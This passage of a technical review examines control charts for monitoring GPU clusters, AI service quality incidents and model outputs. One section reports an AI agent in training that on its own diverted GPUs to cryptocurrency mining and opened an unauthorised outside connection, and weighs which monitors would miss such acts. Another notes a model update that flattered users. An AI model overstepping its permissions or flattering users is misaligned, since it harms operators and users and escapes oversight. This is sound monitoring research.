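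A fault can also spread too quickly for the comparison. At ByteDance, an automatic restart of one network switch takes 32 of a cluster's 600 machines offline. Deng and colleagues found that Minder could hardly identify those machines, because the effects reach others within milliseconds and Minder has only one reading per second. Such events made up less than 1% of cases.

To test Minder on finer data, the researchers slowed the PCIe links of two network cards in a group of four machines and took readings every millisecond. Healthy cards sent their data in a burst and then waited, while the slow cards sent theirs at a low, steady rate. Minder identified both slow cards. One-second averages would probably have hidden the difference, since all the cards had to finish each step before the next could begin.

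Machines doing the same work can also behave differently. In Lablup's cluster, 60 machines trained one model together and saved their progress about every 2 hours and 13 minutes. GPU utilisation dipped on all of them during each save. A chart based on each machine's past might have raised about 11 false alarms a day, while a comparison of utilisation between machines would not have flagged these dips. But 48 of the machines wrote about 26 GB each per save, and the other 12 wrote about 2 GB each. A comparison of storage writes would have flagged those 12 every time, unless the analyst compared them only with each other.

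### Error codes that arrive after the GPU has stopped

The driver's XID codes identify a failed GPU, but Lablup notes that the driver records them only after the GPU has halted. The company looked for earlier signs in about 305 of the 751 metrics it collected. It counted 21 failures in 55 days. For the ten failures in which an XID code established which machine had failed and when, the researchers compared that machine with the 59 others in the job.

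The failing machines differed from their peers, often in operating-system metrics rather than GPU metrics. When the links between GPUs failed on one machine, the number of interrupts its processor handled fell from about 300,000 per 30 seconds to between 70,000 and 100,000, and the number of processes ready to run fell to zero. Both changes came at the time of the XID, not before it. The strongest signal varied between failures, even two of the same type on the same machine.

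A chart of differences between machines would have caught such large changes at the next reading. A single T-squared chart of all 305 metrics would be a poor choice, though. The 59 healthy machines give too few readings at any one moment to estimate its covariance matrix, so the analyst would have to use past data. Based on the earlier calculation for 305 independent metrics, the chart would also take about an hour at this sampling rate to detect a three-sigma shift in one metric, compared with about seven minutes for separate charts.

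Either way, the chart would have identified the failed machine, which the XID had already done. The report lists the low rate of detection before an XID as its main limitation. The analysis was also done retrospectively on known failures, so it gives no false-alarm rate for live use.

One gradual failure would have suited a CUSUM better. GPU hardware replaces defective memory rows with spare ones. On one GPU, the number of rows replaced after correctable errors rose slowly, then jumped from late October and passed 200 within a week. The GPU produced no XID, but operators replaced it on 17 November because its machine no longer detected it. A CUSUM of newly replaced rows could have raised an alarm about two weeks earlier. However, NVIDIA advises that operators can ignore correctable errors, and one case can't show how often such a jump is harmless.

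### Slow machines

Four of Lablup's 21 failures were fail-slow faults. Operators noticed them only by comparing the speed of whole training sessions, because nobody had recorded the time per training step. The operators excluded suspect machines from the main job, and three of the 63 machines accounted for more than half of all exclusions.

Recording the step time would have shown that the job was slow, but not which machine was responsible, because the machines all wait for each other. Liu and colleagues therefore use step time as the main sign of trouble and hardware metrics to find the source. Guard compares each machine's temperature, clock speed, power and network metrics with those of other machines on the same job. It flags a machine only when several metrics deviate for several consecutive periods.

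Some of Amazon's slow machines drew 10–15% less power than the cluster average, although their utilisation and clock speeds looked normal. T-squared can detect this kind of broken relationship if the chart includes power. In a fault that was harder to spot, a GPU's network adapter failed and the communication software silently sent that GPU's traffic through another GPU's adapter. The repair cut the step time from 8.7 to 8.4 seconds. The machine's total traffic could look normal during such a fault, so the chart would need a separate metric for each adapter.

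In a test on 1,000 healthy and 1,000 degraded samples, Guard wrongly flagged 12.4% of the healthy ones and missed 7.8% of the degraded ones. Real clusters have far fewer slow machines than healthy ones. If 10 of 1,000 machines were slow and these rates applied, Guard would find about nine of them and wrongly flag about 123 healthy machines. These flags alone would be a poor basis for replacing hardware. Guard removes flagged machines for offline tests, which take one to two hours, and interrupts the job immediately only when the slowdown is 20% or more.

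Waiting for a lasting deviation reduces false alarms but can miss faults that come and go. *ARGUS* (2026), which describes monitoring for clusters of more than 10,000 GPUs, calls fail-slow events "intermittent and unpredictable". A machine that slows down for one minute in every ten would never meet Minder's four-minute rule. A CUSUM could add up the separate minutes, but with one reading a minute, the usual allowance of 0.5 standard deviations would cancel any shift smaller than 5 standard deviations before the next episode. An allowance of 0.1 would let shifts larger than 1 standard deviation accumulate across episodes, but the chart would then need a higher limit.

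### When the telemetry itself disappears

Sometimes a machine suddenly loses contact with one of its GPUs, which engineers call a GPU falling off the bus. Bidollahkhani and colleagues studied seven such incidents, five of which had complete telemetry. Temperature, power, clock speed and utilisation gave little or no consistent warning. Then some or all of the GPU's metrics disappeared, and the monitoring system received fewer measurements from the machine.

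This finding has two weaknesses. The researchers used the drop in the number of measurements to decide when each incident began, so metrics would be expected to disappear at about that time. They also had only one reading every ten minutes, so they could have missed a short warning. But Lablup's failures were often just as abrupt in data with a reading every 30 seconds, which makes it more plausible that many GPUs fail without warning.

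An ordinary T-squared chart handles missing metrics badly. The formula needs a value for every metric, so if GPU power is missing, the analyst can't compute its difference from the mean. Monitoring software might skip the incomplete reading, so the chart gets no new point and raises no alarm. It might repeat the last value, which makes a lost GPU look like a steady one. It could also compute T-squared from the remaining metrics, with a control limit set for the smaller number of metrics. That is mathematically sound, but if one of four GPUs has vanished, the other three may look normal and the chart may raise no alarm.

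The operator should therefore chart missing data as a separate metric. Suppose a GPU's measurements are missing from one collection in 1,000 by chance, and from nine in ten after the GPU loses contact. In a CUSUM of log-likelihood ratios, each missing collection adds ln 900, or 6.8 nats, and each complete one subtracts 2.3. Three missing collections in a row would raise an alarm even with the limit that suits a large fleet, which takes about half an hour at Göttingen's sampling rate. In one incident there, the routine health check found the problem many hours after the measurements had disappeared.

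The example assumes that chance gaps are independent, but a network problem or a restart of the monitoring software can cause many gaps in a row. Peer comparison also helps here, because the monitoring system is probably at fault when data from every machine disappear together, and the GPU is probably at fault when only its data disappear. The operator also has to adjust the chart for planned repairs and changes to the list of metrics.

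Muritala and colleagues offer a chart for yes-or-no data from many sources, but they assume that yes and no are equally likely in normal operation. Telemetry is nearly always present, so their limits would need to be recalculated.

Bidollahkhani and colleagues also tested whether monitoring data could give earlier warnings. Each detector flagged the most unusual 1% of time windows, about 1.4 a day per machine. With GPU metrics alone, the median warning time was zero for all three detectors. Adding metrics about the machine and the monitoring system raised the isolation forest's average warning time from 20 minutes to 70, but its median was only 15. The average for a simple standardised score stayed at about 17 minutes.

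The events in this test were periods of unusual GPU memory temperature, which the researchers used as a substitute for failures because they had no precise failure times. These figures therefore do not measure warning before a GPU disappeared, and the test gives little evidence about whether missing data can predict a lost GPU, as opposed to revealing one quickly.

### Warnings a day ahead

Sun and colleagues chose four GPU faults that seemed likely to show early signs and trained a separate model for each. The models use trends in the metrics, error counts, the share of missing data, and comparisons with up to seven other GPUs on the same machine and task. The system issues a warning only if enough recent predictions exceed a limit, then suppresses repeat warnings for a while.

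The researchers tested it on later data from 313 GPUs. A warning counted as correct if it came in the 48 hours before the maintenance ticket for the fault.

| Fault | Precision | Recall | F1 | Median lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed replacement of memory rows | 61% | 42% | 0.50 | 22.0 hours |
| Unknown power error | 22% | 70% | 0.33 | 35.6 hours |
| High temperature | 63% | 80% | 0.71 | 23.0 hours |
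| Too many uncorrected memory errors | 67% | 33% | 0.44 | 17.3 hours |

The lead times are evidence of foresight only if precision is also good, because a single warning placed at random in the 48 hours before a ticket would have a median lead time of 24 hours. The samples were also small. The percentages are consistent with 26, 10, 15 and 6 faults respectively, so the system may have predicted only two of the six cases of uncorrected memory errors. A high-temperature ticket might also come long after the GPU has begun to overheat, in which case the system would have detected the problem early rather than predicted it.

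ByteDance then ran a version for one month on more than 10,000 GPUs. This version covered only failures in replacing memory rows and was set to favour precision. It gave 50 alerts, and engineers confirmed 40 of them. With so few alerts, the true precision could plausibly be anywhere from about 67% to 89%. The company keeps the total number of failures confidential, so the share it caught is unknown. Ten false alarms in a month is very few for so many GPUs, few enough that engineers could check every alert.

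The study did not compare its models with a control chart. A T-squared chart of the raw metrics would probably do poorly, because readings from before a fault overlapped heavily with healthy ones in a principal component plot. A separate CUSUM for each fault would be more likely to work, using temperature relative to the neighbouring GPUs for overheating and new memory errors for memory faults. Evidence from repeated readings mattered in this system, where requiring repeated high predictions raised precision for memory-row failures from 29% to 61% but lowered recall from 69% to 42%.

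### What carries over from training to serving

GPUs that serve a model can overheat, develop memory errors or lose their connection to the host machine, just as they can in training. Charts of temperature, error counts and missing data should therefore work for serving with little change.

Peer comparison is harder to transfer to model serving, because each copy of a model receives different requests. Suppose each copy gets 1.25 requests a second, arriving at random, with exponentially distributed answer lengths. The number of tokens requested in a minute then varies by about 16% between healthy copies. Over an hour, the variation falls to about 2%, so the operator can detect small differences only by waiting or by adjusting for each copy's load. Uneven routing would add to the variation. Deng and colleagues think Minder could work for large-scale serving if the machines are similar enough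 and the faults last long enough, but they leave this to future work.

Serving also has the advantage that separate copies of a model do not wait for each other at every step. A slow GPU should therefore mainly delay its own requests, and their latency can help identify it.

Operators can also compare peer GPUs by their results instead of their resource use. In Wang's system, GPUs repeat part of a training calculation from identical inputs and compare short numerical signatures of the results. This can expose a GPU that returns wrong numbers while its speed and power stay normal. An operator could run a similar check on copies of a model in service, but it would not detect the wrong version if every copy had it.

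### Faults that never enter the record

Operators can publish only the faults they found, and each of these studies narrowed the selection further. Deng and colleagues included only faults that engineers could confirm after removing the machine. Bidollahkhani and colleagues had complete telemetry for 15 of 69 GPU incidents. Lablup left out the 11 failures without an XID, although a control chart could have helped most with those. Sun and colleagues excluded fault types that had too few examples or no continuous data from before the fault.

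Recall here is the share of known faults that a system detects. If there had been one undiscovered fault for every two in the dataset, and Minder had missed those too, its recall would fall from 88.3% to 59%. Nobody knows how many faults went undiscovered. A GPU that returned slightly wrong numbers at normal speed and power would count as healthy in these records unless someone had noticed the errors another way.

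## Incident reports of AI services whose quality fell

Users sometimes notice bad answers that an operator's monitoring has missed, and their complaints can lead a company to investigate and publish what went wrong. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has done this twice. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) covers August and September 2025, and *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) covers March and April 2026. Together they describe six faults that made answers worse while the service kept running.

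Failures that return errors are noticed much faster than drops in quality. Anthropic's *Elevated errors across many models* (2026) describes an incident on 16 June 2026 in which the error rate reached about 10%. Anthropic posted a public notice six minutes after the errors began. It took 16 minutes to do so on 24 August, according to *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026), and seven minutes on 22 September, according to its later notice with the same title. The six quality faults lasted from four to 34 days before the first fix.

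| Fault | Began | First fix | Days | What revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouted requests | 5 August 2025 | 4 September | 30 | Investigation after user complaints |
| Corrupted output | 25 August 2025 | 2 September | 8 | The same investigation |
| Compiler error | 26 August 2025 | 4 September | 9 | Effects on one model, then complaints about another |
| Lower default effort | 4 March 2026 | 7 April | 34 | User complaints |
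| Caching bug | 26 March 2026 | 10 April | 15 | User complaints |
| Brevity instruction | 16 April 2026 | 20 April | 4 | Broader tests during the investigation |

### Three infrastructure faults in 2025

On 5 August 2025, Anthropic's routing software began sending about 0.8% of requests for its Claude Sonnet 4 model to the wrong servers. Engineers had set up these servers for an upcoming feature that would allow prompts of up to a million tokens, and ordinary requests got worse answers there. A routine load-balancing change on 29 August sent many more requests to those servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the share reached 16%.

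The share of users affected was higher. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, during this period had at least one message misrouted. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so some users got a series of bad answers.

The misrouting would have shown most clearly on the long-context servers. Suppose that Sonnet 4 received 100,000 requests an hour, of which 500 needed those servers. Misrouting 0.8% of requests would add 800 short ones. Traffic to the long-context servers would rise by 160%, while traffic to the ordinary servers would fall by only 0.8%. If long prompts averaged 300,000 tokens and short ones 5,000, the average prompt on the long-context servers would shrink to about 118,000 tokens. However, servers for a new feature have no history of normal traffic, so the operator would have no Phase I data. A simple rule that flagged short prompts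 on these servers would not have needed that data.

The second fault began on 25 August with a misconfiguration of servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. It occasionally caused tokens that should have been very unlikely to get a high probability. Some users who wrote in English saw Thai or Chinese characters in the answers, and some code contained obvious syntax errors. As with the wrong version of a model, power and time per token probably changed little, but answer lengths might have changed, and some users probably sent their questions again.

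The compiler error affected how the software chose each token. A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and the serving software picks one at random from the most likely candidates. To find those candidates quickly on TPUs, Anthropic used an approximate method, but a compiler bug made it return completely wrong results for certain batch sizes and model configurations, so the software could leave out the most likely token. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden the bug until 26 August, when engineers removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the underlying cause.

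The bug was hard to reproduce because it depended on which operations ran before or after it and whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Anthropic eventually switched to an exact method that was slightly less efficient. A sensitive chart of time per token could therefore have stayed within its limits during the fault and raised an alarm when engineers fixed it.

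Users began to complain in early August, but the company could not at first distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback. It started investigating in late August, when complaints became more frequent and persistent. Complaints rose sharply on 29 August, the day of the load-balancing change, but nobody immediately connected the two. The company's evaluations had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported.

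According to Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the company opened a public incident in the first week of September, about four weeks after the misrouting began. On 9 September it described two faults, and eight days later the full report described three.

InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes Todd Underwood, Anthropic's head of reliability, on capacity and reliability problems during much of July and August, before these faults. If an analyst had used July as the Phase I baseline for a control chart, the data would probably have included some of those problems, which would have widened the control limits.

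### Three product changes in 2026

The faults of 2026 were in Claude Code and two related products. Anthropic could confirm immediately that they had not affected its inference layer, which runs the models, or the API, through which other companies' software uses them. Control charts of the machines could have stayed within their limits throughout and still have correctly shown the state of the machines.

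The first change was to Claude Code's reasoning effort setting, which controls how long the model thinks before it answers. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default from high to medium because some users waited so long that the program seemed frozen. In internal tests, medium effort gave slightly less intelligent results with much lower latency on most tasks. Users soon complained that Claude Code felt less intelligent. They could have raised the setting, but most kept the default, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April.

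A chart of latency or output tokens would almost certainly have raised an alarm in March, but engineers would have correctly dismissed it as the intended effect of their change. They knew that quality would fall a little but misjudged how much users would mind, which a latency chart could not have shown.

The second change was meant to reduce the computation needed to resume a conversation. When a session had been idle for more than an hour, its cached computation had expired, so resuming it required processing the whole conversation again. On 26 March, Anthropic began removing old reasoning from such sessions to shorten the request that resumed them. A bug caused the software to keep removing reasoning at every later turn. Claude kept working, but increasingly without the record of why it had made its earlier choices, and it became forgetful and repetitive.

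This bug also affected resource use. Each removal changed the prompt partway through, which caused repeated cache misses. Anthropic believes these misses explain why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

Suppose that 5% of requests came from affected sessions, that all prompts were equally long, and that the cache hit rate in those sessions fell from 90% to 30%. The overall hit rate would fall from 90% to 87%, and the number of prompt tokens to compute would rise by 30%. If the daily hit rate normally had a standard deviation of two percentage points, the drop would be 1.5 standard deviations. A three-sigma chart with one point a day would take 15 days on average to detect it, which is how long the bug lasted. A CUSUM with the usual settings would take about six days. A separate chart of sessions that had been idle for an hour would probably have raised an alarm on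 the first day.

Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause. The bug had passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of test, and use by the company's own staff. An unrelated change to the display hid it in most command-line sessions, and an internal experiment made it even harder to reproduce. When engineers later gave Claude Opus 4.7 the faulty code and the related repositories, it found the bug, though the older Opus 4.6 did not.

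The third change came on 16 April with the release of Opus 4.7. The new model tended to write at length, so Anthropic added an instruction that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no harm. During the investigation, engineers removed lines of the instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and the company withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

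A chart of answer length could have shown the intended decrease for Opus 4.6, but Opus 4.7 had no earlier record of normal use to compare with. A chart covering both models would have combined the effects of a wordier model and an instruction to be brief, which might have largely cancelled out.

Frequent changes also left little time to establish a baseline. Counting only the three changes and their reversals or fixes, Anthropic altered Claude Code six times between 4 March and 20 April, at most 22 days apart. A chart that used the previous four weeks as its reference set would always have mixed at least two versions of the product. Each change affected a different group of users, so together they looked like a general but inconsistent decline.

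InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that a user, Stella Laurenzo, analysed 6,852 session files with 234,760 tool calls and found that Claude had shifted from studying code before changing it towards editing straight away. The provider's resource metrics would hardly show this, because reading a file and editing it can take similar amounts of computing. Her session files recorded the agent's actions, and the symptoms she reported closely match the causes that Anthropic later identified.

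### Which metrics should have moved

Anthropic published no series of resource metrics for either period, so the table's entries are inferences from how each fault worked.

| Fault | Metric most likely to move | Direction | Would a planned change have explained the alarm away? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouted requests | Traffic to long-context servers | Up | Probably, as preparation for the new feature and later as load balancing |
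| Corrupted output | Answer length, resent requests | Length unclear, resent requests up | Probably, as a side effect of a performance optimisation |
| Compiler error | Answer length, time per token | Unclear, probably small | Probably, as an effect of the new token-selection code |
| Lower default effort | Latency, output tokens | Down | Yes, completely |
| Caching bug | Cache misses, prompt tokens to compute | Up | Only partly, since the change should have reduced computation |
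| Brevity instruction | Answer length | Down for older models, unclear for Opus 4.7 | Yes |

A control chart would most plausibly have helped with the misrouting and the caching bug. Both broke a relationship that engineers could have stated in advance. Long-context servers should receive long prompts, and a change meant to save computation should not increase it. The chart would have needed to separate the affected servers or sessions from the rest, because a fleet-wide average dilutes a fault that affects few requests. An alarm would have shown misplaced traffic or wasted computation rather than worse answers, but repairing the fault would also have improved the answers.

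Before releasing a planned change, engineers could write down which way and roughly how far they expect each metric to move. An alarm that matched the forecast would need no investigation, while one in the opposite direction would be hard to dismiss. This would have made the caching bug more suspicious, but it would not have helped with the lower effort setting or the brevity instruction, which presumably moved the metrics as intended.

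Even a clear resource symptom can have several causes. OpenAI investigated reports that users of its coding agent, Codex, were reaching their usage limits too quickly. It traced some of the reports to fraud-prevention systems that had wrongly restricted certain accounts, and it saw no wider decline in the service.

### Incidents at OpenAI

The incidents OpenAI has published range from nonsense output to faults that the company missed in its own investigation. On 20 February 2024, an update made ChatGPT produce meaningless word sequences. OpenAI's *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024) explains that the programs running the model returned incorrect numbers on certain GPU configurations, which led to the wrong tokens. The company identified the problem seven minutes after announcing an investigation and declared the service normal about seven and a half hours later. The cause resembled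 Anthropic's compiler error, but users could hardly mistake this output for an ordinary bad answer.

A change in a model's character is harder to see in resource metrics, because agreeing with a user takes no more computing than disagreeing. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 that made the model too eager to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

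The most detailed evidence concerns Codex. Complaints grew around the launch of a new model on 15 September 2025, although neither the team's own use nor its main product metrics showed a problem. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that the team found several small faults and some changes in how people used the product, but no single large fault.

Some users complained that tasks took much longer, while the team's measurements showed that latency had improved. These could both be true, because in some sessions the model kept retrying tasks with longer time limits. If each request takes five seconds instead of six but a task needs 15 requests instead of ten, request latency falls by 17%, which a chart would show as an improvement, but the task takes 25% longer.

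More sessions were also using compaction over time, in which the model summarises a long conversation and continues from the summary. Evaluations confirmed that accuracy fell with each additional compaction in a session. The numbers of turns and tokens per session had stayed fairly steady, so charts of those metrics would not have shown the trend. A count of compactions would have shown it without access to the conversation's content.

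The team also found that some older hardware gave slightly worse results, and removed it. Engineers had tested each type of hardware with evaluations and modelled how the share of users who kept using Codex varied with hardware, software version and other factors. This is a peer comparison of hardware types that uses evaluation results and user behaviour instead of temperature or power. A separate bug in token selection made the model switch languages mid-answer, but it affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions.

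An alarm triggered by a falling token count can be false, because an operator who sees only the count cannot tell a useful improvement from a loss of quality. Version 0.45 of Codex used about 10% fewer tokens than earlier versions and performed equally well on a number of evaluations. Anthropic also meant its brevity instruction to reduce tokens, but the instruction made coding worse.

The investigation missed at least one fault. Fitch (2026) reports in *Ghost in the Codex Machine* that a security change released on 1 October 2025 altered the environment in which Codex ran other programs on users' computers. He explains that in some setups those programs fell back to other behaviour without obvious error messages. He reported the cause on 8 January 2026, 99 days after the release and more than two months after OpenAI published its findings. Because the affected programs ran on users' machines,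 charts of OpenAI's servers would have been unlikely to detect the fault.

Resource metrics are much better suited to detecting an incident like that of 10 February 2026. OpenAI (2026) attributes about 105 minutes of failed conversations to a shortage of capacity for one of its models. Such a shortage should appear directly in queue lengths and error rates. A chart might have given some warning if demand had approached the limit gradually.

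### An agent whose traffic set off a firewall

The clearest case of infrastructure monitoring exposing an agent's behaviour comes from training, not from a public service. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes how researchers trained ROME, an AI agent that learns by carrying out tasks, on Alibaba's cloud. The cloud's firewall reported a burst of security violations from the training servers. The alerts included traffic that resembled cryptocurrency mining and attempts to reach internal network resources. The researchers stress that this first signal did not come from their training curves.

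They first suspected a badly configured network or an outside intruder. But the violations recurred at irregular times over several training runs, and their timestamps consistently matched episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. The agent's logs showed that it had started the actions itself, though they were not part of any task or needed to complete one. It had diverted GPU capacity to mining and, in one case, opened an unauthorised connection to an outside computer.

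The firewall checked traffic against security rules rather than measuring its volume. A connection to a forbidden destination can break a rule while adding almost nothing to total traffic, so a T-squared chart of traffic volume might have missed it. Mining would be easier to detect with a chart because training completed per unit of energy should fall, even though GPU utilisation could stay high. The paper gives no power or utilisation readings to test this.

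The researchers also needed the agent's logs to interpret the alarm. Without the logs, they might have kept looking for an intruder. The firewall could raise an alarm only because the agent broke a network rule, so it would not have raised one if the agent had deleted the wrong records through a database connection it was allowed to use.

### How often quality falls unnoticed

These cases cannot show how common such failures are, because companies decide which incidents to investigate and how much to publish. In May 2026, according to AI Scroll's *GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7*, OpenAI's Codex lead announced that his team had fixed two issues that could explain about 48 hours of worse results from GPT-5.5. OpenAI published no formal postmortem, so outsiders cannot tell whether server metrics would have revealed the issues.

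Complaints also detect faults unevenly. A coding agent with many expert users receives detailed reports, while a small service may receive none. InfoQ's account of the 2026 faults quotes a user who points out that people can correct a bad answer in conversation, but in an automated pipeline the damage may appear only several tasks later. Complaints can also increase without any fault, for example when users start giving the model harder work.

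These reports don't contain enough data to calculate a chart's detection rate or false-alarm rate. That would require resource metrics from before and during each incident, and from ordinary weeks in which the metrics moved just as much but the answers stayed good. The reported times to discovery are probably too short, because they include only faults that somebody eventually found.

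## Control charts applied to model outputs and accuracy

Several of the quality failures in the incident reports probably left machine metrics close to normal, so an alternative is to chart the model's outputs or accuracy. The formulas for CUSUM, T-squared and MEWMA stay the same, but the charted variables are forecasts, errors or answers instead of power and latency, and Phase I records how the model normally behaves. The main difficulty is that no software automatically records whether an answer was right.

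Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025) reviewed 136 publications, including blogs and company papers, in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*. They found that monitoring covers the data, the model's behaviour, the infrastructure and responsible use. Correct answers are often unavailable while a system is running, so operators commonly track changes in the inputs or predictions as a proxy for accuracy.

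### Testing forecasts against outcomes

Many models output a probability, such as the risk that a patient will die after surgery. A model is calibrated if events it forecasts at 80% happen 80% of the time. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (Franck, Driscoll and colleagues, 2026) presents a CUSUM chart that detects when a model loses calibration. The chart requires the forecasts and outcomes, but no access to the model's internals.

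The chart compares two explanations of each outcome. Either the forecast p is right, or the true probability is

g(p) = δp^γ / [δp^γ + (1 − p)^γ]

Here δ multiplies the odds of the event, and a γ below 1 corrects an overconfident model by moving every forecast towards 50%. The analyst chooses δ and γ to represent the smallest error worth detecting. The chart accumulates log-likelihood ratios and never falls below zero, like the CUSUM in Lorden's theory.

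Suppose a model gives a 90% probability that a picture shows a vehicle, and the analyst sets δ = 1 and γ = 0.5. The alternative probability is then 75%. If the picture does show a vehicle, the sum changes by ln(0.75/0.9), or −0.18. If it shows an animal, the sum rises by ln(0.25/0.1), or 0.92. A forecast of 50% adds nothing whichever the picture shows, because the alternative probability is also 50%.

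The software recalculates this chart's limit at each step because some forecasts provide much more evidence than others. It simulates thousands of outcomes from the forecasts and sets the limit so that a chosen share of the simulated sums exceeds it. A week of unusually sick patients causes no extra false alarms if the model correctly forecasts their higher risks. This is an advantage over charts of server metrics, which need either a constant normal load or a separate correction for changes in it.

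In simulations with a false-alarm probability of 0.005 per time point, the fault-free ARL was between 205 and 234, close to the intended 200. When the true odds were twice the forecast odds, the chart took an average of 37 time points to signal with one outcome per time point, and 20 with three. These conditions favoured the chart because the researchers had tuned it to the exact error they introduced.

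They also tested the chart on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small pictures, with a neural network that separates vehicles from animals. The network's raw scores were overconfident. By their fitted curve, a score of 0.99 corresponded to a probability of about 66%. They used 2,500 pictures to correct the scores and monitored the next 7,500. The chart raised no alarm.

A second test excluded birds and planes from the training and correction data. The first 3,500 monitored pictures contained neither, and half of the remaining 4,000 showed one or the other. The alarm came at picture 3,533, after about 16 pictures of the new types. A rarer type could take far longer to detect, because each well-calibrated forecast between its appearances lowers the chart's sum on average. Charts tuned to overconfidence, or to events that were more common than forecast, detected the change, while charts tuned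 to the opposite errors did not.

A model's accuracy can change without its calibration changing. If a dirty camera lens lowers a network's forecast probabilities from 90% to 60%, and 60% of the forecasts turn out right, the model is much less useful but still calibrated. Calibration can also worsen while a model still ranks cases well. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) describes a study of seven models that predicted acute kidney injury over nine years. The models continued to rank patients by risk about as well as before, but the forecast probabilities drifted away from the actual rates.

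### Charts on score vectors

An error rate can stay constant while a model becomes wrong in a new way. Suppose a hospital's model forecasts a 10% risk of readmission for every patient, and the true risk changes to 5% for men and 15% for women. With equal numbers of each, the overall readmission rate is still 10%, so a chart of that rate does not show the change.

A chart of score vectors can detect this. An observation's score vector is the gradient of the model's log-likelihood for that observation. Each entry shows how changing one parameter would affect the fit to that observation. The entries average zero over the training data because training found the parameters that fit it best. If the relationship between inputs and outcomes later changes, the averages usually move away from zero. In the hospital example, a model with one parameter for each sex would get a negative average for men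 and a positive one for women.

In 2023, Zhang, Bui and Apley proposed putting these vectors into a MEWMA chart. Wu and Apley kept the chart but changed the method for setting its control limit in *Bootstrapped Control Limits for Score-Based Concept Drift Control Charts* (2026). The older method fits the model to one half of the data and takes the limit from the other half. For a false-alarm probability of 0.001, the second half needs at least 10,000 observations.

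The new method uses all the data for both purposes:

- The software draws a random sample from the training data, with repeats, and fits a new copy of the model to it. Each sample leaves out about 37% of the observations.
- The left-out observations stand in for future data. The software draws many artificial streams from them and computes the MEWMA statistic for each stream.
- After repeating this with many copies of the model, the analyst sets the limit at the value that 0.1% of the statistics exceed.

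The left-out observations are few, so their average differs from the true average by chance, which makes the statistics vary too much. Wu and Apley derive a correction. Without it, the variance in their first example would be about 25% too large, and the chart would be slow to detect changes.

That example uses a straight-line model fitted to 2,000 observations. After 200 new observations, half of the data began to come from a slightly different line, and in a typical run the chart raised an alarm 58 observations later. The shift in the average score vector has a Mahalanobis length of about 0.56, while the average squared error rises by 0.44 of its standard deviation, so the score vector gives somewhat more evidence of the change. The false-alarm probability stayed near the intended 0.001 with the bootstrapped limit but exceeded 0.06 with the older limit.

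Wu and Apley control the probability of a false alarm at each observation rather than the average run length, because simulating the run length would take too much computing. The two measures are not interchangeable here, because each new observation has a weight of only 0.01 in the moving average, so successive values are nearly the same and false alarms come in clusters.

The second example is a neural network with a few thousand parameters. The researchers charted only the 33 parameters of its last layer, and the false-alarm probability again stayed close to the intended value. A large language model would be much harder to monitor this way, because the analyst would need the right answers, access to the model's gradients and, to follow the method exactly, around 100 retrained copies. A small classifier that sorts requests or filters answers would be a more realistic candidate.

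### Charts on internal representations

In the last layer of a network like this, each entry of the score vector is the prediction error multiplied by one of the numbers passed on by the earlier layers, which form the network's internal representation of the input. An analyst who doesn't know the right answer can't compute the error but can still chart the representation. Malinovskaya, Mozharovskyi and Otto proposed such charts in 2024.

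A representation chart could detect images from a new type of scanner, or a request in a language that users rarely wrote in before. It would probably also detect the wrong version of a model, since different weights produce different representations. It cannot detect a change that affects only the correct answer. If new medical guidelines reclassify a borderline scan as suspicious, the scan still produces the same representation.

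The number of dimensions is also a problem. A representation with 4,096 numbers has a covariance matrix with about 8.4 million separate entries, so the analyst would have to reduce the representation to principal components first and might discard the ones that matter.

### Breast-cancer detection by patient group

Kundu, Doo and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI*, trained a model on 217,672 mammograms from Emory University. The model found 68% of positive cases overall (its sensitivity), but only 51% among white patients aged 80 or over. A case counted as positive if a radiologist had rated the mammogram as suspicious or worse, so the labels are partly human judgements.

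To simulate a changing population, the researchers drew 200 batches of 1,000 mammograms. From batch 101 on, they raised the share of one patient group by 30 percentage points and ran a CUSUM on the sensitivity of the whole batch.

| Group added | False alarms before the change | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander patients | 1 | 1 batch |
| Patients aged 80 or over | 4 | 2 batches |

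The delays are surprisingly short. A batch contains only about 34 positive cases, so chance alone should give its sensitivity a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points. With a limit of four standard deviations and the researchers' allowance of 6 points, sensitivity would have to fall by about 22 points to trigger an alarm within two batches. Adding 300 patients from a group with somewhat lower sensitivity would not lower it that much. The researchers probably used a smaller standard deviation, which would also help explain four false alarms in 100 batches, or the cumulative sum may already have been close to the limit when the change began.

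The chart can show that the clinic is seeing more patients for whom the model works badly, but not that the model has become worse for one group. The operator would need a separate chart for each group to detect that, and some groups are very small. The whole dataset includes only 67 positive mammograms from Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander patients, or about one in every 3,250 mammograms. At a clinic with the same mix and 1,000 mammograms a week, a CUSUM that gives one false alarm per 370 positive cases would need about 69 positive mammograms from this group to detect a fall in sensitivity from 68% to 48%, which would take more than four years.

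### The case for statistically valid monitoring

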